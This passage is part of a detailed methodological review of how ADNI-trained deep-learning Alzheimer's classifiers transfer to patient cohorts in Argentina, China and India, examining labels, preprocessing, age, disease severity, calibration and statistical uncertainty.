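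The amyloid rates in ADNI give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Among 100 ADNI participants with mild dementia, about 25 would have no amyloid, and among 100 normal participants, about 35 would have it. A classifier that reproduced the clinical labels perfectly would label 75 of the 110 people with amyloid as having dementia and 65 of the 90 without it as normal. Its sensitivity for amyloid would be 68% and its specificity 72%, which gives an AUC of 0.70 for a classifier with only yes-or-no output.

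A change of labels could therefore lower a perfect score to slightly below those in FLENI100, without any change of country or scanner. The real effect was probably smaller, because the networks give graded scores, and people with dementia but no amyloid may have less typical scans and so score lower. FLENI's controls were also patients who had been sent for two PET scans, so ADNI's rates may not apply to them.

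FDG scans may not contain enough information for a classifier to score much higher against biomarkers. *Deep learning-based amyloid PET positivity classification model in the Alzheimer’s disease continuum* describes a network trained specifically to predict amyloid from FDG scans, using ADNI and the Korean cohort KBASE. Its average AUC was only 0.811 on held-out participants from these two studies and 0.798 on 100 patients from Severance Hospital in Seoul. By that standard, 0.71 to 0.76 in FLENI100 is a moderate shortfall, and 0.96 was not a realistic target.

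### Labels read partly from the scan itself

FLENI600's labels have a different problem, because doctors assigned them from the PET images alone, including the same FDG scans the networks then had to classify. People labelled AD had both the characteristic pattern of low glucose use on the FDG scan and amyloid on the PIB scan, and controls had normal results on both.

This makes the task easier. Suppose 100 people have amyloid, 70 of them with the typical FDG pattern, and 100 people don't have amyloid, 80 of them with a normal FDG scan. A classifier that recognises the FDG pattern perfectly has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% for amyloid. Under FLENI600's rules, the 30 people with amyloid but no typical pattern and the 20 people without amyloid whose FDG scans look abnormal fit neither definition. The same classifier makes no mistakes on the remaining 150.

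That probably explains much of why every network scored higher in FLENI600 than in FLENI100. A person with another brain disease that lowers glucose use could be a control in FLENI100, where only the biomarkers had to be negative, but not in FLENI600. A hospital would have to diagnose such people too, so FLENI100 is the more realistic test, although it is smaller.

The AUC of 0.82 on FLENI600 is also more disappointing than it looks. If doctors could see the characteristic pattern in every AD scan and judged every control's scan normal, a network that had learned the pattern properly should have scored close to 1. Biological differences between Argentine and North American patients don't readily explain the shortfall, because the patients in the AD group showed the expected pattern. Remaining technical differences between the scans seem a more likely cause, although the doctors may also have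 accepted milder or less typical patterns when the amyloid scan was clearly positive.

### Other differences between the scans and the patients

The Argentine and ADNI scans differed in many technical ways. FLENI used one scanner, a General Electric Discovery 690, while ADNI's scans came from many machines. Each Argentine scan had 47 slices 3.27 mm thick, whereas ADNI's processed scans had 96 slices of 1.5 mm. To give the transformer 77 slices, the software filled each new position with a copy of the nearest original slice, so at least 30 of the 77 were duplicates. This made the images change in steps, unlike the ADNI scans used to train the network.

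ADNI also rotates every brain to the same orientation, and in the most fully processed version it blurs all scans to a resolution of 8 mm, roughly that of its least sharp scanners. *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models* (2024) used that version specifically to reduce differences between scanners. Massaroli and colleagues mention removing the skull and resampling the scans to a common grid, but they don't mention rotating or blurring the Argentine scans to match ADNI's. If a head in an Argentine scan was tilted differently, the eighth of its 16 slices would have shown different anatomy from the eighth slice in ADNI.

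Timing is a less likely cause. Both studies began the FDG scan 30 minutes after the injection. FLENI's patients had received PIB earlier the same day, but its radioactivity halves about every 20 minutes. By the start of the FDG scan, the PIB left in the body had roughly 3% of the activity of the FDG.

The participants' ages also differed. ADNI's ranged from 55 to 96 and FLENI100's from 43 to 90, so the Argentine group included some patients younger than any in the training data. Early-onset AD often affects the brain in a somewhat different pattern. FLENI600 has no record of age, which rules out matching or reweighting by age.

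Men made up a larger share of the AD group than of the comparison group in ADNI (60% vs. 49%), but a smaller share in FLENI600 (46% vs. 56%). A network that had learned from ADNI to treat male brains as slightly more likely to have AD would have been less accurate in Argentina as a result. The effect would be small, though, since ranking people by sex alone gives an AUC of only about 0.55 in ADNI and 0.45 in FLENI600.

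Massaroli and colleagues describe the Argentine cohort as demographically distinct, but they report no ethnicity or ancestry for it. Many people in Buenos Aires descend mainly from European immigrants, so the patients' ancestry may not have differed much from that of ADNI's participants. The researchers also did not train a network on FLENI's own scans. Bae and colleagues trained such a local model when they compared ADNI with a Korean hospital, and found that about half of the apparent loss arose because the Korean cohort was harder to classify. The Argentine cohort could also have been harder to classify, which would explain part of the drop.

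### Did every network lose ten points?

The paper concludes that every model's AUC fell by at least 0.10 in Argentina. This is true of the two-class results, where the losses ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, but not of the networks trained to distinguish three diagnoses (CN, MCI and AD). The table shows the pruned ResNet's results for both tasks, with per-image z-scores.

| Training task | ADNI | FLENI100 | FLENI600 |
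|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Three classes | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The three-class network's score dropped by only 0.02 in FLENI600. Across all the three-class networks with min-max or per-image scaling, the drop was 0.02 to 0.06 in FLENI600 but at least 0.10 in FLENI100.

But the three-class network's AUCs of 0.84 and 0.82 come from different tasks, so the small difference between them does not measure how well it transferred. In ADNI, the AUC measures how well the network separates three groups, and the MCI group overlaps with both of the others. The ADNI labels were also the diagnoses at each person's last visit, while the test scans were often from the first, so the network partly had to predict how people would be diagnosed years later. The Argentine data have only two labels, AD and not AD.

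The two-class comparison has the opposite fault, because Massaroli and colleagues chose ADNI scans that were easy to tell apart. For people who progressed from MCI to AD, they used the latest scan labelled AD, when the disease was most advanced. For people who progressed from CN to MCI, they used the earliest scan labelled CN. They left out people who had MCI from the start and never progressed. This left almost nobody between CN and AD, whereas both Argentine groups could include people with MCI.

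The two versions of the pruned ResNet performed about equally well on the Argentine patients. The apparent loss in FLENI600 is either 0.17 or 0.02, depending almost entirely on which ADNI test is the baseline. A fairer estimate would need an ADNI test set with the same mix of MCI and the same biomarker rules as FLENI100. Researchers could assemble one, since many ADNI participants have had amyloid scans.

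### What the occlusion maps can show

Massaroli and colleagues also used occlusion sensitivity to examine which parts of the brain Inception relied on. Ibáñez and Moguilner, in *Harnessing Visual Artificial Intelligence to Unveil Dementia in Global and Diverse Settings*, describe this method as covering one part of an image at a time and observing how the model's performance changes. If covering the parietal cortex greatly reduces the network's confidence that a person has AD, the network was relying on that region.

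For ADNI patients with AD, the maps generally highlighted regions where AD is known to lower glucose use. In the Argentine scans, the important regions were more scattered and less consistent. Massaroli and colleagues suggest that differences in brain structure or image intensity might be responsible, and in their discussion they attribute the change to both demographics and scanning.

The maps cannot show which of those causes was responsible. A network would probably produce a scattered map for either an atypical brain or an ordinary brain in a badly scaled or tilted scan. The published maps are a few examples from one network, and even within ADNI they were less clear for people without AD. A more informative experiment would map the same Argentine patients twice, once with global and once with per-image z-scores. If the focus on the parietal cortex returned with per-image scaling, intensity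 would be the likely cause. Averaging the maps separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses would show whether scattered maps coincide with errors.

### MRI scans from Latin America

A larger MRI study was more encouraging. Moguilner, Whelan and colleagues (2023), in *Visual deep learning of unprocessed neuroimaging characterises dementia subtypes*, used scans from 3,000 people with AD, behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (which usually begins with changes in personality and conduct) or neither. Their DenseNet, a type of CNN, classified standardised 3-tesla scans from the "Global North" well. It also generalised to standardised 3-tesla scans from Latin America and to routine 1.5-tesla scans from clinics there. The results held whether or not the groups were matched demographically.

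The network worked on raw scans, without the usual cleaning and alignment. This is compatible with the Argentine evidence that preprocessing is so important, because a network can learn to ignore differences in brightness or position if its training scans contain enough of them. ADNI removes most of these differences when it processes its PET scans, so a network trained on the processed scans depends on new scans being processed the same way.

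Occlusion maps from the MRI study highlighted mainly the hippocampus for AD and the insula, a region involved in emotion and social behaviour, for frontotemporal dementia. These regions are plausible for the two diseases, which suggests that the network was not relying on scanner differences alone.

The MRI result weakens the argument that Latin American brains are inherently difficult for such networks, but it does not show what caused the loss at FLENI, because the two studies used different types of scan, diagnoses and training data. Models trained on local data can also separate patients from controls in the region. In Moguilner's *Multi feature computational framework for combined signatures of dementia* (2022), a model built with data from 76 AD patients and 152 healthy controls in a Latin American consortium had an AUC of 0.95. That model also used cognitive tests, and its controls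 were healthy, so its task was easier than telling apart the patients in FLENI100.

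## China: patients are still ranked well, but the threshold moves

The Argentine tests used PET scans whose equipment and processing differed a good deal from ADNI's. *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an MRI classifier on 1,105 scans from 722 people in Beijing, prepared with the same software as the training scans. Without retraining, the classifier separated AD patients from healthy controls with an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.963 in ADNI. The real loss is probably larger than the difference between these AUCs, because most of the Chinese patients were sicker than ADNI's, which should have made them easier to recognise. The best cut-off in the Beijing group was 0.38 instead of the usual 0.5.

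*Interpretable MRI-Based Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Risk and Progression* is an earlier version of the same study, so the two papers count as one test.

### From recognising sex to recognising Alzheimer's disease

ADNI has too few participants to train a very large network from scratch. The team therefore first trained a CNN to tell men's brains from women's, an easier task with plentiful data, using scans from more than 200 sites and scanners. They then kept the network's early layers, which detect simple features, replaced the later ones with a smaller set, and trained this network to recognise AD using 6,856 scans from about 1,078 ADNI participants. Reusing a network this way is called transfer learning.

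The team tested the classifier within ADNI using leave-sites-out validation. They divided ADNI's sites into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 94% between the groups. They kept sites separate because ordinary cross-validation splits people at random, so scans from one machine end up in both the training and test sets, and a network can benefit from having learned that machine's quirks.

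They also tested the classifier on three other Western cohorts. The table compares those results with the ones from Beijing.

| Cohort | Scans, patients / controls | Mean age | AUC | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, sites left out | 2,186 / 4,671 | 76 | 0.963 | 0.5 | 84% | 94% |
| AIBL (Australia) | 115 / 554 | 74 | 0.966 | 0.5 | 88% | 96% |
| MIRIAD (Britain) | 409 / 235 | 70 | 0.994 | 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
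| OASIS (US) | 137 / 986 | 75 | 0.976 | 0.5 | 93% | 91% |
| Beijing | 125 / 348 | 66 | 0.913 | 0.38 | 95% | 86% |

Leave-sites-out validation predicted the AUC in Australia almost exactly but overestimated it for Beijing. The method tests a model on new scanners and staff, but it can't test new entry rules, a different age range or a different population, because every ADNI site recruits under the same protocol. The held-out ADNI sites were also not entirely new to the network, which had already been trained to identify sex using scans that included ADNI's.

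### A younger cohort

The Beijing participants belong to SILCODE. Li, Wang and colleagues designed the study to predict which people with subjective cognitive decline (SCD) will develop MCI, as they describe in *Sino Longitudinal Study on Cognitive Decline (SILCODE)* (2019). *Relationship between Urinary Alzheimer-Associated Neuronal Thread Protein and Apolipoprotein Epsilon 4 Allele* reports that the study recruits through public advertisements and memory clinics. At their first visit, 211 of the 722 participants were healthy controls, 235 had SCD, 193 had MCI and 83 had AD.

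The AUC of 0.913 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.883 to 0.940, which excludes ADNI's 0.963, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier ranked a control above a patient in about 9% of pairs in Beijing and 4% in ADNI. Some participants had several scans, but using only the last scan from each person gave almost the same AUC (0.909).

Lu and colleagues think age may be the most important reason for the drop. The ADNI participants in the training data averaged 76 years, while the Chinese patients averaged 70.6 and the Chinese controls 64.9. The researchers therefore selected Chinese patients and controls who matched their ADNI counterparts in age. In this subset, the AUC was 0.962. Taken at face value, this means that age, rather than ethnicity, scanner or diagnostic rules, explains the whole drop.

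The idea is plausible because a network trained mainly on people in their seventies has had few examples of patients aged 60. Falahati and colleagues also found that the patients their classifier missed were younger than those it detected. In the full cohort, the controls were almost six years younger than the patients, so ranking people by age alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.68. ADNI's patients and controls are about the same age, so age would be of little use in the matched subset, yet the AUC still rose.

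Still, the evidence is weak. Lu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that the sample was small. The subset's confidence interval (0.917 to 0.992) overlaps the full cohort's. Selecting people by age may also have changed the subset's mix of severity, sex or schooling, and the main article doesn't report these for the subset.

The British result also suggests that age isn't the whole explanation. MIRIAD's patients averaged about 70, like the Chinese patients, and the same classifier achieved its highest AUC on MIRIAD. If age was the problem in Beijing, the difference may lie in the controls, who were five years younger than MIRIAD's, or in a minority of much younger patients. Plotting scores against age, separately for patients and controls, would show which group was responsible.

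### Sicker patients and healthier controls

SILCODE's doctors diagnosed AD only in people who scored at least 1 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, whereas ADNI also accepts patients who score 0.5. The Chinese patients averaged 17.0 on the MMSE, compared with about 23 for ADNI's patients when they join. ADNI's first phase admitted nobody below 20. If the Chinese scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the scans labelled AD came from people who scored too low to enter ADNI.

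The gap in severity may be somewhat smaller than it appears from these figures. The Chinese patients had only 9.6 years of schooling on average, which tends to lower MMSE scores, and the ADNI test data included follow-up scans from patients who had declined since joining. But the Clinical Dementia Rating is based on an interview about memory and daily life, so it should depend less on schooling.

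The classifier's earlier results show roughly how well it does with patients this ill. MIRIAD's patients averaged 17.4 on the MMSE, and the AUC was 0.994. OASIS patients had to score at least 1 on the Clinical Dementia Rating and no more than 22 on the MMSE, and the AUC was 0.976. Compared with these two cohorts, the AUC loss in Beijing was 0.06 to 0.08 instead of 0.05. Neither comparison is exact, because MIRIAD has only 69 participants and the OASIS controls also had to pass a strict MMSE cut-off.

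The Beijing controls were also easy to classify. The main analysis left out SILCODE's SCD group, which consists of people who worry about their memory. That group's scores averaged 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the controls and 0.72 for the patients. If the scores are normally distributed, the published means and standard deviations imply an AUC of about 0.82 for separating AD patients from people with SCD. The same calculation gives 0.91 for separating patients from the healthy controls, which agrees with the published result. In the Netherlands, where all the controls had SCD, Bron and colleagues' ADNI-trained classifiers had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90, even though the Dutch patients had milder dementia. The Chinese result looks better than the Dutch one only because the task was easier.

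### Choosing a cut-off

Lu and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.38 because it had the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of all possible cut-offs. At 0.38, the classifier correctly classified 119 of 125 patient scans (95.2%) and 298 of 348 control scans (85.6%).

They chose the cut-off on the same scans they used to measure its performance, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. 0.38 came out best partly by chance, and that part of its advantage won't recur in new patients. It would be fairer to choose the cut-off on half of the participants and measure sensitivity and specificity on the other half.

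A clinic that installed the software without local data would have used the original cut-off of 0.5. The main article leaves the results at 0.5 to its supplement, but its other figures narrow them down. Raising a cut-off can't increase sensitivity or reduce specificity. Since 0.38 gave the highest sum of the two, balanced accuracy at 0.5 can't be above 90.4%. The bell-curve calculation puts about 80% of the patients' scans above 0.5, but this is probably too low, because it also puts 86% above 0.38, where the true figure is 95%. With the original cut-off, the clinic would therefore have missed at least 6 of the 125 patient scans, and perhaps as many as 25, with at most 50 false alarms.

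Lu and colleagues made a risk map for each person by inserting small cubes of that person's brain, one at a time, into an average brain that scored almost exactly 0.5, and recording how the score changed. They sorted the patients' maps into three types. All the patients the classifier mistook for healthy people belonged to the smallest type, with 14 members, whose maps highlighted the midbrain and not the hippocampus. These patients may have an unusual form of the disease. But the maps come from the classifier itself, which probably would not have missed a patient whose hippocampus raised the score sharply.

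### Did the scores really shift?

More of the controls had high scores in Beijing than in Australia, even though a best cut-off below 0.5 might suggest that Chinese participants scored lower than Western ones. With the cut-off lowered to 0.2, the classifier gave false alarms on 11.5% of control scans in Australia. In Beijing it gave false alarms on 14.4% at 0.38, and at 0.2 it would have given at least as many. The Chinese controls were younger than the Australians and had no memory complaints. Normal ageing therefore can't explain their higher scores, but the scanner, the population or a difference in how the software handled the images might.

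The 0.5 cut-off was not clearly the best choice in ADNI either. It gave a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 94%, so a lower cut-off might have balanced the two better. In *BrainImageNet*, the instructions for the software, Yan recommends 0.3 for screening, which catches more patients but produces more false alarms. Because 0.38 is within the range the developers already considered reasonable, the controls' scores are better evidence of a shift than the cut-off is.

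The classifier's average score across the patient and control scans in Beijing was about 0.34, but only 26% of the scans came from patients. It therefore overestimated risk on average, so its calibration intercept must be negative. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the intercept is about −0.8 and the calibration slope is close to 1, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to an actual probability of about 31%. Roughly a third of the shift comes from the smaller share of patient scans in Beijing, 26% compared with 32% in ADNI.

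If those estimates are about right, recalibration would be simple:

1. Convert the score to log-odds. For a score of 0.60, this is 0.41.
2. Add the intercept of −0.8, which gives −0.39.
3. Convert back to a probability, which is about 40%.

A hospital needs diagnoses for a sample of its own patients to estimate the intercept, and it would need a new estimate if the share of people with AD changed. Recalibration can correct misleading probabilities, but the AUC would remain 0.913 because a patient and a control with the same score would still get the same probability.

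Recalibrating the probabilities also doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. After this correction, an original score of about 0.69 would mean an even chance of AD, whereas the Youden cut-off is 0.38. The Youden index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight regardless of how few patients there are, so it favours a lower cut-off when patients are a minority. A hospital choosing people for an expensive or risky treatment might want a higher one. Lu and colleagues recommend the classifier for screening because of its high sensitivity, but they warn against treating the score as a precise probability without recalibration.

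### Who went on to develop dementia

The researchers also followed 474 people who did not have AD at their first visit and came back at least once. Over up to 14 years, 60 of them progressed to AD. The classifier, using the cut-off of 0.38, had flagged 52 of those 60 at the first visit. It had flagged 177 people in all, so 29% of those flagged progressed, compared with 3% of the other 297.

These numbers sound impressive, but the doctors' diagnoses did better.

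| People singled out at the first visit | Number | Later progressed | Share of the 60 progressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the classifier flagged | 177 | 52 (29%) | 87% |
| Everyone with an MCI diagnosis | 124 | 57 (46%) | 95% |

Flagging everyone with MCI would have found more of the future patients than the classifier did, with fewer false alarms. The classifier is therefore useful only if it adds information to the diagnosis. Among people with MCI, it did. Of the 82 it flagged, 49 (60%) progressed, compared with 8 of the other 42 (19%). Half of the flagged group had progressed by an estimated 31 months. After adjustment for age, sex and education, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with a 54% higher rate of progression (95% confidence interval 13 to 109%). The researchers did not adjust for memory scores, so it's unclear how much a scan would add to an ordinary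 memory test.

The classifier was much better at finding people who would progress than at ruling out those who wouldn't. It flagged 49 of the 57 people with MCI who progressed, but also 33 of the 67 who didn't, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 68%. The length of follow-up varied, so some of those 33 may have progressed after they left the study.

Outside the MCI group, the classifier flagged 95 people who were healthy or had only SCD, and three of them progressed. Lu and colleagues suggest that many healthy people with high scores are likely to develop AD later. Their data offer little support for this so far, since none of the 155 healthy participants progressed, but these participants were young and the disease can take decades to develop.

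The abstract states that the model identified 90.5% of high-risk individuals two to three years before diagnosis. That figure is the share of future AD patients' scans from that period that scored at least 0.38. The share fell to 78.3% for scans three to five years before diagnosis and 57.1% for scans 5 to 14 years before. All five periods together included only 88 scans, and the researchers urge caution about the earliest period. The preliminary version claimed that the model identified 86.7% of people at risk more than five years in advance, but that figure is the share of patients flagged at their first visit (52 of 60), regardless of how soon afterwards they progressed.

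### A weak link to tau in the blood

SILCODE's diagnoses are clinical, like ADNI's, so its labels are more comparable to ADNI's than the Argentine labels are. But some patients diagnosed this way may have had a disease other than Alzheimer's, so Lu and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with several substances in the blood. One was p-tau217, a form of tau that counts as evidence of Alzheimer's under the Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria.

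People with higher classifier scores had more p-tau217, but the relationship was weak. After adjustment for age, sex and education, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a p-tau217 level 0.09 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.16). The score explained only about 1% of the remaining variation in p-tau217.

Within the separate groups, the association was significant only in healthy people, where it was stronger (0.20). This may be because blood markers change fastest before symptoms appear, as Lu and colleagues point out, but it may also be due to chance. The researchers tested 14 cognitive and blood measures in each of three groups. About two of these 42 tests would reach significance by chance, and four were significant. The result for p-tau217 in healthy people was not especially strong (p = 0.019).

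The comparison that would matter most for the diagnosis is missing because only eight of the 125 AD scans came with a p-tau217 measurement. That is too few to determine whether the classifier's apparent errors were errors in the clinical labels. The ratio of two forms of amyloid in the blood was not associated with the classifier's scores. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to their laboratory method, which reflects amyloid in the brain poorly.

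### Is the model "population-robust"?

The abstract calls the classifier "population-robust", and the study supports a more limited version of that claim. A model trained mainly on white North Americans ranked Chinese patients above Chinese controls in about 91% of pairs, using images from a scanner that wasn't used for its training data. The sample was also large for this kind of test. *Heterogeneous progression of AT(N) biomarkers in data-driven subtypes of Alzheimer’s disease*, for example, describes an external check of ADNI-trained models on ten Chinese patients.

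But every scan came from a single 3-tesla General Electric machine at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, so the effects of the population and the machine cannot be separated. Using one machine may also have made the AUC higher than it would be across several hospitals. If another hospital's machine gave everyone higher scores, a healthy person scanned there could rank above a patient scanned at Xuanwu, lowering the combined AUC. A cut-off of 0.38 might also work at one hospital but not the other.

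The participants were all Han Chinese, so the study didn't test whether the classifier works for China's other ethnic groups. Unlike Bae and colleagues in Korea, Lu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on local scans. They explain that having data from only one site made it difficult to both adjust the model and test it.

SILCODE could provide a better test. *MCP-1 levels in astrocyte-derived exosomes are changed in preclinical stage of Alzheimer's* describes the project as a consortium of 94 hospitals in 50 Chinese cities. If other hospitals in it have suitable scans, researchers could fix the cut-off at 0.38 in advance, apply the unchanged classifier, and report sensitivity, specificity and calibration for each hospital.

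## India: no drop at all, and a gain from pooling two training cohorts

A small test in India found no loss of accuracy. In *Comparison of Explainable AI Models for MRI-based Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, Chattopadhyay, Joshy and colleagues (2024) trained a network on ADNI to separate people with dementia from healthy controls. Its balanced accuracy was 0.78 in ADNI and 0.80 in Bengaluru. Adding scans from another American cohort to the training data raised the Bengaluru figure to 0.87. These results are early and come from a four-page conference paper that is mainly about ways of visualising which parts of a scan a network relies on, and that gives no AUCs or confidence intervals.

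### Three training sets

The network was a DenseNet, the type of CNN that Moguilner and colleagues used on Latin American MRI scans. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained one copy on ADNI, one on data from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), and one on both. NACC collects records from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States, and its participants, like ADNI's, are mostly of European ancestry.

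The Indian scans came from the National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences (NIMHANS) in Bengaluru, and the researchers used them only for testing.

| Cohort | Training scans | Share with dementia | Mean age in training (SD) | Test set: dementia / controls | Mean age in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 3,318 | 41% | 75.9 (6.7) | 183 / 228 | 74.2 |
| NACC | 1,361 | 37% | 71.2 (10.9) | 63 / 602 | 69.7 |
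| NIMHANS | none | | | 98 / 128 | 66.9 |

The next table gives the balanced accuracy of each network in each cohort.

| Trained on | ADNI | NACC | NIMHANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| NACC | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so in one respect this was a harder test than the AUC comparisons in other countries. But 0.78 is a low starting point, which leaves less room for a drop. The classifiers that Wen and colleagues compared had balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.89 in ADNI, and *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging-Based Dementia Diagnosis* (2026) reports 0.834 for a three-dimensional model in NACC.

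The network may also have relied on signs that are easy to see in scans from any scanner. The researchers shrank each scan to 80 × 80 × 80 voxels, which blurs fine detail, and their maps of influential regions highlighted the ventricles. Those maps came from NACC participants, though, so they don't show what the network used in India.

### How a shift can leave accuracy unchanged

The Indian participants were about nine years younger than the people in the ADNI training set. Younger people usually have less atrophy, so a network trained on ADNI might give the Indian participants lower Alzheimer's scores. It would then miss more patients but raise fewer false alarms. For example, if sensitivity fell from 78% to 70% while specificity rose from 78% to 90%, balanced accuracy would rise from 0.78 to 0.80, even though the network would miss 30% of patients instead of 22%.

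The paper doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, so it's unclear whether this happened. Readers can sometimes work them out from the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, but the published F1 scores are hard to interpret. For the NACC network in its own cohort, the paper reports an F1 of 0.81 and a balanced accuracy of 0.79. With 63 patients among 665 people, the usual F1 score for dementia could be at most about 0.74 at that balanced accuracy, even with no false alarms. Either the researchers calculated F1 another way or one of the figures is wrong.

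The same group found clearer signs of a shift when they estimated healthy people's ages from brain scans. In *Brain Age Analysis and Dementia Classification using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chattopadhyay, Joshy and colleagues, 2024), a network trained on ADNI's structural MRI scans was wrong by an average of 5.6 years in ADNI and 9.8 years at NIMHANS. The network was weak to begin with, since by a rough calculation, guessing ADNI's average age for everyone would give errors of about 6 years in ADNI and 9 years at NIMHANS.

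The group also used diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue and is sensitive to white matter damage. A network that used one diffusion measure had an error of only 3.4 years in ADNI but 8.2 years at NIMHANS, so it lost most of its ability to predict age in India.

Differences in age range may explain much of this. The brain-age paper also tested a published model trained on UK Biobank, and its error was smaller in India (3.9 years) than in ADNI (5.5 years). The UK Biobank participants whose scans the group used for its own networks had an average age of 64, closer to the Indian average of 67 than to ADNI's 74.

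### How ill were the Indian patients?

NIMHANS labelled people who scored 0.5 on the Clinical Dementia Rating as having MCI and those who scored 1 as having dementia, according to *Microstructural mapping of neural pathways in Alzheimer’s disease using macrostructure-informed normative tractometry* (Feng, Chandio and colleagues, 2024). An earlier paper on the cohort, *Differentiation of Early Alzheimer's Disease, Mild Cognitive Impairment, and Cognitively Healthy Elderly* (Joshi, Bharath and colleagues, 2019), describes its 50 patients as having mild AD.

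ADNI's patients can be even milder, because ADNI accepts a score of 0.5 for dementia. *Diagnosis and prognosis of Alzheimer's disease using brain morphometry* reports an average score of 0.82 for 48 AD patients from ADNI2. If they all scored either 0.5 or 1, about 17 (36%) scored 0.5. Under the rule at NIMHANS, those patients would have counted as having MCI, and the Indian test excluded people with MCI.

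This could hide a real loss in performance. Suppose the ADNI network detects 65% of patients who score 0.5 and 85% of those who score 1. Its sensitivity is then 78% with ADNI2's mix of patients and 85% in a cohort where every patient scores 1. That difference raises balanced accuracy by almost 0.04, even though the network is no better. If balanced accuracy rose by only 0.02, something else must have lowered it by about 0.02.

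The brain scans give less support to the idea that the Indian patients were sicker. Feng and colleagues compared the effect of dementia on white matter in the two cohorts, adjusting for age and sex, and found that most effects were smaller at NIMHANS. They think differences in sample size and age probably explain this, but they don't rule out a real difference between the populations. White matter damage also differs from the atrophy visible on an ordinary MRI scan.

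Other possible explanations are harder to check. The published ages are averages for the whole cohort, so it's unknown whether the Indian controls were younger than the patients, as controls were in the Netherlands, Japan and China. Feng and colleagues had no education data from NIMHANS. They also note that doctors in the two countries used cognitive tests in different languages, and that nobody had put the tests on a common scale before the diagnoses were made.

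The diagnoses seem to have been consistent within the Indian project. *Diagnostic Concordance between Clinical Dementia Rating, Hindi Mental State Examination* (Gowda, Aparna and colleagues, 2025) compared three assessments of 85 participants, 14 of whom had AD. The Clinical Dementia Rating agreed with the psychiatrists' diagnoses at 0.95, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Hindi Mental State Examination, a 31-point test designed for India, agreed with them at only 0.48. A classifier that used test scores as inputs might therefore transfer poorly to India, as it might to Korea.

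### What 226 people can establish

The standard error of a balanced accuracy depends on the number of patients and the number of controls:

standard error = ½ × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / patients + specificity × (1 − specificity) / controls]

If sensitivity and specificity were both 80% in India, the standard error of balanced accuracy would be ½ × √(0.16/98 + 0.16/128), or about 0.027. The 95% confidence interval around 0.80 would then run from about 0.75 to 0.85.

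The ADNI result has a standard error of about 0.021. Combining this with the standard error of the Indian result gives an interval for the change between cohorts that runs from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.09. The Indian test therefore rules out a very large drop, but not a moderate one.

The precision of a balanced accuracy estimate depends largely on the smaller group, whether patients or controls. NACC's test set had 665 people, almost three times as many as NIMHANS's, but its standard error was also about 0.027 because only 63 of them had dementia. Measuring a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to within ±0.02 would require about 770 patients and 770 controls.

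The ADNI network scored 0.80 (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.85) and the pooled network scored 0.87 (0.83 to 0.91). Both networks classified the same people, so an easy set of patients would have helped both. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't establish whether the networks differ. That depends on how often one network was right about a person and the other was wrong.

If error rates were the same for patients and controls, the ADNI network made about 45 mistakes and the pooled network about 29. The difference of 16 could have arisen in several ways. The last column shows how often a difference at least this large would occur by chance if the networks were equally accurate.

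| Mistakes the pooled network corrected | New mistakes it made | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | below 0.01% |
| 26 | 10 | about 1% |
| 45 | 29 | about 8% |

The last row is correct only if the networks never made the same mistake, which is unlikely because they shared 3,318 training scans. The gain is therefore probably not just due to which 226 people were tested. Chattopadhyay and colleagues could settle this by publishing how many people the networks disagreed on.

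But some of the difference between 0.80 and 0.87 could also come from chance in training. A network starts from random values, so two copies trained on the same scans can give different results, especially in a new cohort, and the paper gives only one result for each training set. Pooling did not improve results in the American cohorts, where the pooled network scored the same as the ADNI network in ADNI and 0.03 below the NACC network in NACC.

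### More data or more varied data?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that more diverse training data exposed the pooled network to more of the variation between brains and made it less likely to learn quirks of a single cohort. They also mention the larger amount of data and a better balance between patients and controls.

Class balance is the least convincing explanation, because it hardly changed. Scans from people with dementia made up 41% of ADNI's training data and 40% of the pooled data. The share in the Indian test data was 43%, so pooling made the training balance slightly less like the test balance.

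The amount of data is a more plausible explanation for the gain. Pooling added 41% more scans, and may have increased the number of people by more than 41% because ADNI scanned many participants repeatedly. But the ADNI network trained on 2.4 times as many scans as the NACC network and scored only 0.02 higher in India, so it would be surprising if 41% more scans added 0.07.

The remaining explanation is diversity, though not necessarily ethnic diversity, since neither American cohort included many people of Indian descent. Age may have mattered more. If ages follow a bell curve, about 9% of ADNI's training scans and 35% of NACC's came from people younger than 67, the average age in the Indian test. Pooling would have raised the number of such scans from about 310 to about 780. NACC's scans also came from different machines and research centres. Neither kind of variety was enough alone, because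 the network trained only on NACC scored 0.78 in India.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the amount of data fixed:

1. Train one network on 1,300 ADNI scans, one on 1,300 NACC scans, and one on 650 from each, with the same share of dementia in every set and, if possible, one scan per person.
2. Repeat the training several times with different random starts and different selections of scans.
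3. Test every network on the same Indian participants.

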